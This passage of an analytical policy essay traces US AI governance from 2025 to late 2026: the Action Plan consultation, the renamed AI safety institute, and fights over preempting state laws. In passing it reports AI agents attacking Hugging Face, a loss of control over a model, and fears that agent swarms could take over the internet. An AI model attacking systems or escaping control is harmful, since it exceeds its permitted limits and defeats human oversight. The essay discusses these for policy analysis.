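Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so the order's reporting duty counts as dropped. The Republican election platform had promised the revocation on the grounds that the order "hinders AI Innovation". The argument about innovation clearly came before the decision, but so did the change of party control, and nobody can separate their effects in this case.

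Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Its stated policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The word "safe" appears in it only in the title of Biden's order, which Trump had revoked. Trump gave his advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days to write a plan for carrying out the policy. He also told agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever obstructed the new policy. Officials had to reconcile a safety programme with dominance to keep it, but could end one without showing that doing so was safe.

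On 6 February, officials asked the public in a *Request for Information* (National Science Foundation, 2025) which policy actions would sustain American dominance and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from holding back private companies' innovation. They added that Biden's order had imposed such burdens. In a press release, *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (White House, 2025), the administration called the plan the first step in "securing and advancing American AI dominance". Officials had therefore told respondents the problem, its cause and the remedy before anyone commented, doing three of the four things Entman thought a frame can do.

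Respondents could still raise any topic, and the twenty or so suggested topics included risks, explainability, and technical and safety standards. The request had no rating scales. Someone worried about losing control of AI could write up to 15 pages about it, which the European Commission's closed questions had not allowed in 2020.

Five days after the request appeared, Vice President Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris. It was the third summit in a series that Britain had started in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit, and France had changed the name. Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the closing declaration, which about 60 countries supported. The speech came too late to shape the White House's question, but respondents still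 had a month to answer. OpenAI (2025) quoted Vance in the opening paragraph of its submission.

### Who answered and what they asked for

The federal research office NITRD ran the consultation. Its *Comments Received* contains the 10,068 responses left after officials removed duplicates and irrelevant ones. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank, used AI to sort them. According to IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), 9,313 responses, or about 93 percent, came from individuals. Around 95 percent of these dealt with copyright, often with its effects on artists, and most were very short and hostile to AI.

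IFP then focused on 721 submissions from organisations, because these were the most likely to contain policy ideas. (Others count 755 organisations, the number left after subtracting the individuals.) The 721 submissions contained 4,784 recommendations. IFP tagged 1,129 as about infrastructure, 721 as about security, and 605 as about evidence of risks, though one recommendation could have several tags.

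About one in eight recommendations was about finding out how dangerous AI is. Organisations asked for standard risk tests that developers or outside auditors would have to run, a system for reporting incidents, and research on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. They also wanted the government to fund a body of experts such as the AI Safety Institute. Although the request for information presented regulation as the problem, respondents submitted hundreds of proposals for more oversight.

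Most of these proposals did not come from the companies that build the most capable models. IFP found that frontier developers concentrated on global engagement, infrastructure and deregulation, while avoiding ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. This finding is an average across a very small group, and Anthropic is an exception. Developers could also leave the discussion of risks to the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they fund. *FMF Response* (2025) says the Forum develops best practices for managing the most significant risks. Some developers may therefore have used their own submissions for what they wanted most.

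### The Harvard study and its labels

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, looked more closely at how respondents argued. They read 45 submissions themselves, including those of 16 large technology companies, and had a language model classify all 10,068. The model chose from six worldviews:

- accelerationists, who want speed and few rules
- responsible AI advocates, who stress fairness and accountability
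- open AI innovators, who favour open-source models and shared data
- safety advocates, who put long-term and catastrophic risks first
- public interest AI, for people concerned with rights and public welfare
- national security hawks, who treat AI as a strategic asset

Each comment could receive up to two labels. The model discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or vague, and gave the other 9,583 a total of 18,703 labels.

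Companies agreed that America should lead and that regulation should be light, but disagreed about much else. Carvão and colleagues placed OpenAI, Meta and Amazon among the accelerationists. Microsoft and IBM argued that customers adopt AI only if they trust it, though IBM wanted voluntary impact assessments instead of compulsory outside audits. Venture capital firms were the most hostile to rules, and Andreessen Horowitz objected to regulation based on "speculative fear". Few companies advocated for safety, with Anthropic the notable exception.

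This last finding depends partly on how the researchers defined their labels. They instructed the model to classify a comment as "National Security Hawk" if it emphasised American leadership in international competition. The model was not to label such a comment "Responsible AI", even if it discussed risk governance, unless it clearly focused on fairness or ethics. But the White House had asked how to sustain American dominance, so anyone hoping to persuade it had reason to write about competition. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a nonprofit, organised its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) around building trust in American AI, denying advantages to adversaries, and preparing to adapt. The model could easily classify a safety proposal written in those terms as hawkish.

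The rule did not exclude the "Safety Advocate" label. A comment could receive two labels, so it could count as both hawkish and safety-minded, which is how Carvão and colleagues describe Anthropic. But if a company asked for fewer rules, warned about China and offered its models for government testing, the first two themes would probably use up its labels, leaving none for safety. The researchers compared two language models, which agreed on about 85 percent of the worldviews, but this initial check came before they refined the instructions, and both models could have made the same mistakes.

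The flaw is more serious for the totals than for the finding about industry, because the researchers read the large companies' submissions themselves. They may even have been too generous to these companies. They counted Intel as a safety advocate mainly for its proposals on secure hardware, which can protect a model from theft but does little to stop the model from misbehaving.

### OpenAI and Anthropic on China

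OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote about China and DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had impressed the industry in January. In Entman's terms, they largely agreed on the problem but proposed different remedies.

| Subject | OpenAI, 13 March 2025 | Anthropic, 6 March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson of DeepSeek | America's lead is narrow and shrinking | Government must be able to test any new model quickly |
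| Government testing | Voluntary, in exchange for relief from state laws | Build the capacity now; require tests if evidence shows critical risks |
| AI Safety Institute | Perhaps "reimagine" it | Preserve it |
| State AI laws | Override those on the security of frontier models | No request |
| Copyright | Protect training on copyrighted works | No request |
| Chip exports | Let more countries buy freely, but not China | Restrict more chips and allow fewer unreviewed orders |
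| Information about models | Protect what companies share with government | Encourage companies to disclose how they test and secure models |

OpenAI reasoned that American states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so each new law gives China an advantage. It counted 781 proposed state bills on AI that year and named California's vetoed SB 1047 as the sort of law it wanted Congress to override. It applied the same reasoning to copyright, saying "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on anything and American ones could not.

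This argument applies to good rules as well as bad ones, because almost any duty on American developers gives some advantage to rivals not bound by it. OpenAI would need to show that a particular duty would burden developers enough to affect the race, and it gave no estimate of this. In 2024 it had told Senator Wiener that a federal framework should deal with the risks SB 1047 addressed. The federal framework it now proposed would operate on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Companies that took part would get help with security, easier access to government contracts and protection from liability.

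Anthropic (2025) pointed to China to argue for restrictions. It reported that R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner was obviously malicious, and concluded that the government needed to test powerful models "foreign or domestic". Anthropic also disclosed that its own latest model was better than earlier ones at supporting parts of biological weapons development. It warned that the theft of a single frontier model could badly damage American export controls, because the thief would get what the restricted chips had been used to produce. On this argument, protecting models from theft helps the United States compete with China.

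Both companies had commercial interests in what they proposed. OpenAI was defending itself against copyright lawsuits from newspapers and authors, and tighter chip controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But Anthropic also faced copyright lawsuits and did not raise copyright, so its commercial interests do not fully explain what it asked for.

Alignment hardly appears in either document. Anthropic came closest in the last item of a list of security measures, which proposed studying the requirements for "sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models", meaning models that act largely on their own. It did not ask the government to test whether models deceive their developers or resist shutdown. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had cautiously favoured SB 1047, which covered serious harm by a model acting with little human oversight. Anthropic may have concluded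 that this administration would listen only to security arguments, or it may have considered weapons the more immediate danger. If the first explanation is right, the frame affected the requests before any official read them, so counting which requests succeeded would underestimate its influence.

Other respondents used the frames in less predictable ways. Just Security reports that the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, disliked export controls and complained of a "risk-only" mindset but wanted to keep the AI Safety Institute. The center feared that without federal standards, states would adopt conflicting rules. Google argued against compulsory disclosure on security grounds, saying it could give malicious users a "roadmap" around a model's safeguards.

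### Which requests reached the plan

The administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. According to CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), which reprints parts of the plan, its introduction says the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy. It has no legal force of its own.

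IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the plan with the organisations' comments. The table combines that comparison, the submissions, and the plan's text as copied in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

| Request | Who made it | Result in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and data centres | Most large developers and many others | Met, with faster permits |
| AI education and retraining | Universities, companies and others | Met |
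| A continuing role for the standards institute NIST | Many organisations | Met, but NIST must remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk guidelines |
| Relief from state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta and investors | Partly met, through conditions on federal funding |
| Interpretability research | Organisations concerned with evidence of risks | Met |
| Government tests for national security risks | Anthropic and others | Met, without a duty on developers |
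| Common standard for disclosure by developers | Anthropic | Absent |
| Guardrails for high-risk uses | Many organisations | Almost absent |
| Federal privacy law | Many organisations | Absent |
| Copyright protection | Nearly all individuals | Absent |

A match between a comment and the plan does not show that the comment influenced the plan. Anthropic praised the administration in its submission for treating energy supply as a "Day 1 priority", so on energy it was asking for more of what officials already wanted.

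The plan does not mention copyright, although around 8,800 individuals had written about it. Trump did discuss it in his speech announcing the plan, and sided with developers by saying that enforcement should not go so far as to inhibit innovation. The omission also suited developers, who could keep training their models while the courts decided. The number of people who made a request clearly did not determine its success. Most of these comments were too short to help anyone draft a policy, but officials could still see what the writers wanted.

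According to IAPP, even organisations that shared the administration's priorities saw some need for guardrails on high-risk uses, so lack of demand does not explain their absence from the plan either. Officials wrote in the plan that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". This is the innovation frame, and one would expect people who hold it to leave out guardrails. However, the omission is weaker evidence of the frame's influence than it first appears, because a president cannot create new duties for private companies by publishing a plan, and this plan contains no legislative proposals.

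The administration was also willing to burden developers for other purposes. It proposed that federal agencies buy large language models only from developers whose products are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Few organisations had asked for this. Developers must spend money to meet this condition, as they would to meet a safety condition, yet officials did not treat it as red tape. Their objection to burdensome requirements therefore depended on the purpose of a requirement as well as its cost.

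One of the plan's first proposals was to continue the consultation's approach with another request for information, this time only about federal regulations that hinder AI. Respondents who thought a rule was missing would have had trouble raising that in their answers.

### Safety research for defence

The plan nevertheless includes a good deal of safety work. Officials admitted that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this makes AI systems hard to predict. They proposed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness. Robustness means that a model keeps working properly when somebody tries to make it fail. Safety researchers usually use "control" to mean keeping a model from doing harm even if it has aims of its own, so the programme could fund work on alignment risk.

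The plan gives a different reason for the research, which is that unpredictable models are difficult to use in defence and breakthroughs would let the country use AI systems "to their fullest potential in high-stakes national security domains". CSET also identifies this as the reason. On the outcome scale, this fits "kept under a different purpose".

| Safety work in the plan | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
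| Interpretability, control and robustness | Make AI predictable enough for defence and other high-stakes uses |
| Evaluation methods and guidelines | Measure reliability and performance, and help agencies comply with existing law |
| Incident response | Limit damage to critical services and infrastructure |
| Sharing information on AI threats | Protect infrastructure from attack |
| Tests of frontier models | Find national security risks |
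| Biosecurity | Stop malicious users from making dangerous pathogens |

The change of purpose may matter little for interpretability. A commander cannot rely on a model that deceives its users, so the army and a researcher worried about loss of control both want to detect deception. Their interests differ more on publication, because military results may stay secret. They also differ more on what counts as success, because a model may be reliable enough for a particular military task and still pursue an unintended aim in other circumstances.

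The government would do, fund or recommend almost all of this work. The plan does not require any developer to test a model before release, report an incident to the public or hold back a dangerous system. The strictest biosecurity measure would require federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers. Officials were thus prepared to impose a duty to prevent a catastrophe on laboratories and their suppliers rather than on AI companies.

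Readers disagreed about the value of the plan's safety content. The advocacy group ARI put the investment in interpretability "at the heart" of the plan and saw many of its provisions as part of an emerging bipartisan consensus. Raj Korpan, in comments published by Brookings, saw a shift away from safe and accountable AI. He pointed out that the plan relied on the National Science Foundation for much of this research while the administration was gutting the agency. Both views can be right, because officials can sincerely want the research and still fail to fund it.

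Anthropic welcomed the research and testing but wanted developers to report publicly on their safety tests. It also criticised the administration for again allowing sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip that is particularly good at running models. Officials had restricted the chip in April, as Anthropic had asked, but reversed the decision in July, arguing that it was better for Chinese developers to depend on American chips than to buy from Huawei. Anthropic thought the sales wasted an opportunity to extend America's lead. Both sides appealed to competitiveness and still disagreed, even though the question was about competing with China.

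### An institute with three names

The AI Safety Institute is a useful test of whether vocabulary matters, because its name changed while much of its work continued. Under Biden the institute, part of NIST, tested models by agreement with developers, wrote guidance and worked with similar institutes abroad, but had no power to regulate. Its first director left in February 2025, and according to press reports its staff were not part of the American delegation to Paris.

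Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), on 3 June 2025. Carvão, who had also worked on the Harvard study, saw the change as a sign of new priorities, because in AI governance "language is never neutral".

The center's new tasks closely resemble OpenAI's March submission. OpenAI had suggested turning the institute into a single "front door" for AI companies, and Lutnick made it their primary point of contact. OpenAI wanted the government to check foreign models for "back doors or malign influence", and the U.S. Department of Commerce told the center to look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence". Both also wanted it to compare American AI with adversaries' AI and to work with companies on a voluntary basis. OpenAI had separately asked the government to stop other countries from imposing their legal regimes on American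 AI firms, and the center's tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

This is the best evidence from the consultation that a submission may have influenced an official text. It is not proof, because such phrases are common in security policy and company representatives had other ways to reach officials. Respondents had also agreed that the government could reuse their words without attribution, so officials did not need to acknowledge copying a passage. OpenAI did not get everything it wanted, since the center could not offer companies protection from state laws or liability without an act of Congress.

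Anthropic's main request also succeeded. The government kept the institute under another name and preserved voluntary testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The Action Plan then gave the renamed institute a role in at least a dozen proposed measures, including the DARPA research programme. In September 2025 the institute published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that covered their security, their performance and how far they repeated Chinese government positions.

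In the months after the renaming, the center lost less than its critics feared. The most important change in its duties was that it now had to defend AI developers against foreign regulators while still looking for faults in their models. If it reported serious dangers in American models, it would give those regulators an argument for regulation. Removing "safety" from the name did not oblige the US or Britain to give up safety work. Britain renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute three days after Vance's speech, but announced a £15 million programme of alignment research that July.

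The center's troubles in 2026 had more to do with leadership and control. In June a House committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the center in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, 2026, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*). That would make the center harder for a president to abolish. A month later its director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months in the job (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

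By October the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, said that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official mentioned coordination problems.

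In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the center as "tiny", without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. The article also reported concerns about its independence. The center's changing names would not have revealed any of this. It was still publishing its findings after officials removed "safety" from its name, but had stopped by the time they added "super intelligence", a term especially common among people who fear losing control of AI. Competitiveness arguments may have contributed to the halt in publication, since bad test results could embarrass American companies, but nobody has shown that they did. The vacant directorship and the move to the White House are at least as plausible as explanations. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell whether the center still looks for the safety risks implied by its original name.

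## The attempt to override US state AI laws

OpenAI and other companies had asked the White House to free them from state AI laws, but the White House could only use its Action Plan to threaten states with the loss of some federal money. Congress can go further and preempt state laws. It came closest in the spring of 2025, when the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. Trump pursued the same aim by executive order that December. In 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed replacing state laws on the most capable models with federal duties. By early December 2026 Congress had passed neither the moratorium nor this proposal.

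### The ten-year moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill by a single vote. One clause would have stopped states and cities from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Laws that apply to everyone, such as those against fraud, would have stayed in force. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that this moratorium would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing". Its supporters warned that America would otherwise lose an AI arms race to China, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a law article that rejects the idea that one must choose between security and regulation.

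Senate rules required everything in the bill to concern the budget. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the commerce committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition for receiving federal broadband money.

The most important opposition came from Republicans. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect children online and Nashville's musicians, whose voices a 2024 state law protects against AI imitation. In late June she agreed with Cruz on a five-year version that exempted laws on both subjects, unless they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. She soon withdrew from the agreement, saying that technology companies could still exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri objected that states could not protect their residents under the measure. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia had voted for the bill without noticing the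 clause, which she now called a violation of states' rights. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, also defended states' power to legislate.

On 1 July the Senate voted to remove the clause, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against removal. Opposition to the clause was weaker than this margin suggests, because Cruz and other supporters also voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed.

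These Republicans hardly disputed that America was racing China, but they talked about the people left out of that argument. They could name the laws those people would lose, while supporters of the override gave a general warning about the future harm of keeping them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had endorsed the compromise, but the White House needed nearly every Republican vote for its tax cuts and had little reason to risk those votes over AI.

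None of the objections was mainly about catastrophic risk. Greene came closest when she warned that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. If the House's clause had become law, California could not have enforced SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later. State laws on catastrophic risk survived largely because the moratorium also threatened laws protecting children and singers.

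### Trump's order of December 2025

DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) reports that Congress failed again that autumn to pass a moratorium, and that an early draft of an executive order leaked on 20 November. Trump signed the final version on 11 December. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that companies had to be free to innovate "without cumbersome regulation" to win. He complained that fifty different sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for start-ups, that some state laws force "ideological bias" into models, and that some reach beyond state borders.

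A president cannot preempt state laws alone, so Trump used other means:

- The attorney general had to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states on it would lose some of their broadband money.
- Other agencies had to consider making their grants depend on a state not enforcing such laws.
- The federal communications regulator had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
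- Trump's advisers had to draft a preemption law for Congress.

The advisers' draft was not to affect state laws on child safety, most rules on data centres, or the states' own purchase and use of AI. Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation With Limited Exceptions* notes that the leaked version contained no such exemptions. Trump also wrote that the national framework should protect children and respect copyright, which were close to Blackburn's two main concerns.

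The exemptions did not cover catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department also had to identify laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that might violate the constitutional right to free speech, and SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. The White House had exempted the issues on which Republicans had resisted the moratorium, but it kept up the pressure on other state AI laws.

Trump clearly adopted the competitiveness frame, since he gave the race as his reason for the order. But the order's details fit the frame less well. Its complaint about ideological bias has little to do with speed, and its complaint about start-ups does not apply to SB 53, which exempts small developers from most of its duties. Access is again a competing explanation, because the order gave the president's special adviser on AI a part in almost every task. David Sacks, a technology investor who wanted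 light regulation, held that post at the time.

The order did not stop the states, since New York and Illinois both enacted their laws on the most capable models afterwards.

### The China argument, premise by premise

Supporters of preemption can appeal to people who fear catastrophe as well as to investors. For that audience the argument needs three premises:

1. A patchwork of state laws slows American developers down.
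2. The delay is long enough to give Chinese developers the lead.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse for safety than an American lead under lighter rules.

If all three are true, even someone who mainly wants AI to be safe should want Congress to override state safety laws.

The first premise is weakest for the laws on catastrophic risk. Bullock, an AI safety lawyer, describes the transparency provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws as substantially identical. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills failed and that the more modest ones that became law match existing industry practice. The laws still differ in some ways, such as their deadlines for reporting incidents, but a company large enough to be covered can meet the shortest deadline everywhere.

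The premise is more convincing for other AI laws. A small company that sells a hiring tool or a chatbot across the country faces rules that differ between states, and it has fewer lawyers to handle them. But even there, the premise only supports having a single law, and a strict federal standard would end the patchwork just as well as a light one.

The size of the American lead matters for the second premise. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) compared the benchmark scores of models that anyone can download with those of the best closed models available to the public. The best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found that downloadable models lagged further in cybersecurity. Neither figure covers models that companies have not released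 to the public.

A rule that delayed every American release by three months could erase a three-month lead. SB 53 contains no such rule, and American companies still had the strongest public models in December 2026, almost a year after it took effect. This is only weak evidence that regulation is harmless, because SB 53 is so light, but SB 53 is the kind of law that Congress was being asked to override.

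The federal government caused a much clearer interruption on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used its export control powers to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to a new model, Fable 5, because of a security weakness. According to Bullock, Anthropic in practice had to withdraw the model from the public. The ban was temporary. SB 53 gives California no comparable power.

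Whether the third premise holds depends on the danger. If the worry is that an authoritarian government will have the best hacking tools or weapons, who leads matters a great deal. It matters less if the worry is loss of control, since the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to an American company. The premise also compares a Chinese lead with an American lead under lighter rules, so each safeguard that Congress removes makes an American lead look worse.

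### Two critics of the race, and the replies to them

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts that AI is a national security problem and asks whether deregulation would solve it. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that it would, and thinks this belief relies on three assumptions: that a technological lead lasts, that regulation slows innovation, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.

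Abiri argues that it makes no sense to give up lasting safety for an advantage that disappears within months. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. These figures are from early 2025, but the three-month lag in late 2026 supports the same conclusion. He also argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and investors.

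His answer to the third assumption depends on the time horizon. In the near term, deregulation removes protections against cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation. Somewhat later, it lets small groups use AI to develop biological weapons that once required a state laboratory. In the long term, competing countries rush to build systems more capable than people, having given up the tools to control them.

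AI's rapid spread can also be used to argue against Abiri's position. If Chinese developers catch up within months, an American rule against dangerous outputs protects the world only until then, because anyone who wants a weapon can turn to a less restricted Chinese model. This is a serious objection to relying on national rules against misuse, although a few months may be enough to repair vulnerable software. The objection is weaker against rules on loss of control, because an American developer can keep its own model from escaping regardless of what Chinese developers do.

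A short lead might also matter more than Abiri allows. If AI begins to speed up its own development, a company three months ahead could use its best model to build the next one and extend its lead. But Abiri most fears a loss of control in this same situation. Someone who thinks such a speedup is likely has reason to want both the lead and the safeguards, and the China argument supports only the lead.

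In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that American companies and politicians speak of a race to superhuman AI with more confidence than the evidence about China's aims justifies. He thinks this rhetoric is dangerous partly because it could start a real race if each side comes to believe the other is racing.

Officials could reply that they cannot base policy on a guess about another government's intentions, and that Chinese models have come close to the American ones whatever Beijing intended. That is a good reason to protect American technology and watch Chinese progress, but it does not show that the first side to build superhuman AI wins everything. Without that belief, it is harder to justify giving up safety rules for a few weeks' advantage. Abiri's case does not depend on this dispute, because he assumes for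 the sake of argument that the race is real.

### The June 2026 draft as a bargain

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model better at hacking than any earlier model. Bullock writes that officials in Washington who had spent months dismissing security risks from AI then began to speak of balancing innovation and safety. The announcement also persuaded Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, to work with Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the bill to put CAISI into law. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and had been looking for a Democratic partner for months.

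A 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act was published on 4 June. According to the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, Congress would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risk, report serious incidents, and hire outside auditors licensed by CAISI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the audits would happen twice a year.

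The federal duties were in several ways stricter than the state ones. Developers could face fines of up to $1 million a day, while SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. The auditors would judge whether a company's safety plan was adequate as well as whether the company had followed it. The Commerce Department could also set minimum standards for the plans. California cannot do that, so a company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a framework in cursory, general terms, as Bullock says xAI does.

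Bullock also thinks federal licensing would improve on the Illinois audits. In Illinois, developers choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to compete for business by being lenient. Under the draft, CAISI could revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence or used outdated methods.

The sponsors described all this in the language of competitiveness. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan promised to meet the threats from AI "without smothering American innovation", and Obernolte wanted the country to keep leading the world. In 2025 Republicans had used the same kind of language to argue for a moratorium with no federal duties in return. The sponsors were now using it for a draft that required audits, which California had dropped from its own law. Mythos had appeared between the two proposals,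 so new evidence of danger probably explains the audits better than any change in language.

### Why safety groups and Democrats rejected it

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported. Their commission on AI said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". As Bullock points out, this is an odd complaint about the most ambitious federal safety framework anyone had yet proposed. Most other critics objected to the override of state laws that came with it.

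Accounts differed even on which state laws the bill would override. The bill would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on how people use or deploy one. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the frontier AI laws in California and New York would survive. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" them, along with the Illinois law. Her office also listed among the affected laws a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

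Bullock expects that courts would have applied the override more broadly. The draft defined development to include choosing what to train a model for, training it, and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. A state might require companies to stop their chatbots from harming children and call this a rule about use. If companies could comply only by retraining the model, a court might treat it as a rule about development. Bullock cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling certain meat because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government may do. On this reading, the draft would also have overridden Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

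Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by states into a federal maximum. His group had already run advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought a national standard should be at least as protective as the state laws it overrides.

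People worried about catastrophe turned down stronger rules on it partly because they were thinking about future state laws. States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, and Bullock expected them to pass stricter ones between 2027 and 2029 as the dangers became harder to deny. Another reason was that the Commerce Department would have run the system, and Lutnick had generally been sceptical of AI safety. The draft also left unclear whether a developer had to fix the problems its auditor found.

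Safety groups also had a political reason not to trade away the state laws that defenders of children and artists cared about. Those defenders had beaten the moratorium, and safety groups could hardly expect their help again after such a trade. Bullock, who favoured a federal system, concluded that the draft as written would do more harm than good, but he would have accepted a law that overrode only the state rules it replaced.

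The draft also lacked a powerful backer. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies. The administration thought the draft regulated too much, while most Democrats objected to how much state law it would preempt.

### The narrower bill of July 2026

Trahan and Obernolte introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on 21 July. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) says that preemption now covers the same matters the bill regulates. States could not impose new duties on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still pass laws to protect minors, even if those laws affected developers. This was close to the trade Bullock had said he would accept.

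| | House moratorium, May 2025 | Executive order, December 2025 | Draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws at risk | Nearly all laws specific to AI | Laws that federal officials call onerous | Laws on developing models | Catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| Duration | Ten years | Until Congress acts | Three years | Permanent |
| Laws on child safety | At risk | Exempt from the proposed federal law | Partly at risk | Exempt |
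| New federal safety duties | None | None | Published plans, incident reports, audits | The same, plus emergency orders |

The bill text published by the Office of Lori Trahan (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, a stronger measure than any state had adopted. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Anyone who deliberately violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The government would have to show adequate evidence if the developer asked for a hearing.

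The same section would bind the government, because no official, including the president, could restrict a model on these grounds except through the new procedure. Officials who feared a catastrophe and wanted to repeat the improvised ban on Fable 5 would have to follow that procedure and give written reasons.

The rules on incidents were also broader than California's. Developers would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. This requirement would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which SB 53 probably does not cover. Whether the bill applied to a developer also depended partly on its AI spending, which is a better guide than revenue to how capable its models might be. A company with revenue of $60 million that had spent $1 billion on AI would have to publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly audit, while SB 53 would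 exempt it from most duties. Only the largest developers, with at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need a licensed assessor to report on them at least every six months.

Other changes went the opposite way, removing the three-year limit on preemption and the protection for employees who report violations. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson welcomed the revisions but pointed out that states would lose their powers immediately, while the market for licensed assessors would take years to develop. He also objected that developers would decide for themselves whether to release a dangerous model. The bill defined acceptable risk as risk outweighed by a model's expected benefits, and developers have strong reason to expect large benefits.

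The sponsors may have left employee protection for a separate bill rather than dropping it as a concession to business. According to Capitol Releases, they had kept only the parts of the June draft that concerned commerce. The consumer group Public Knowledge supported the new version. A statement welcoming its support also referred to a race, but one "against the clock" before the next major incident.

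### The "hoax" and the midterm elections

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and asked the government for help with international coordination. Eighteen months earlier, OpenAI had told the White House that state safety laws gave China an advantage.

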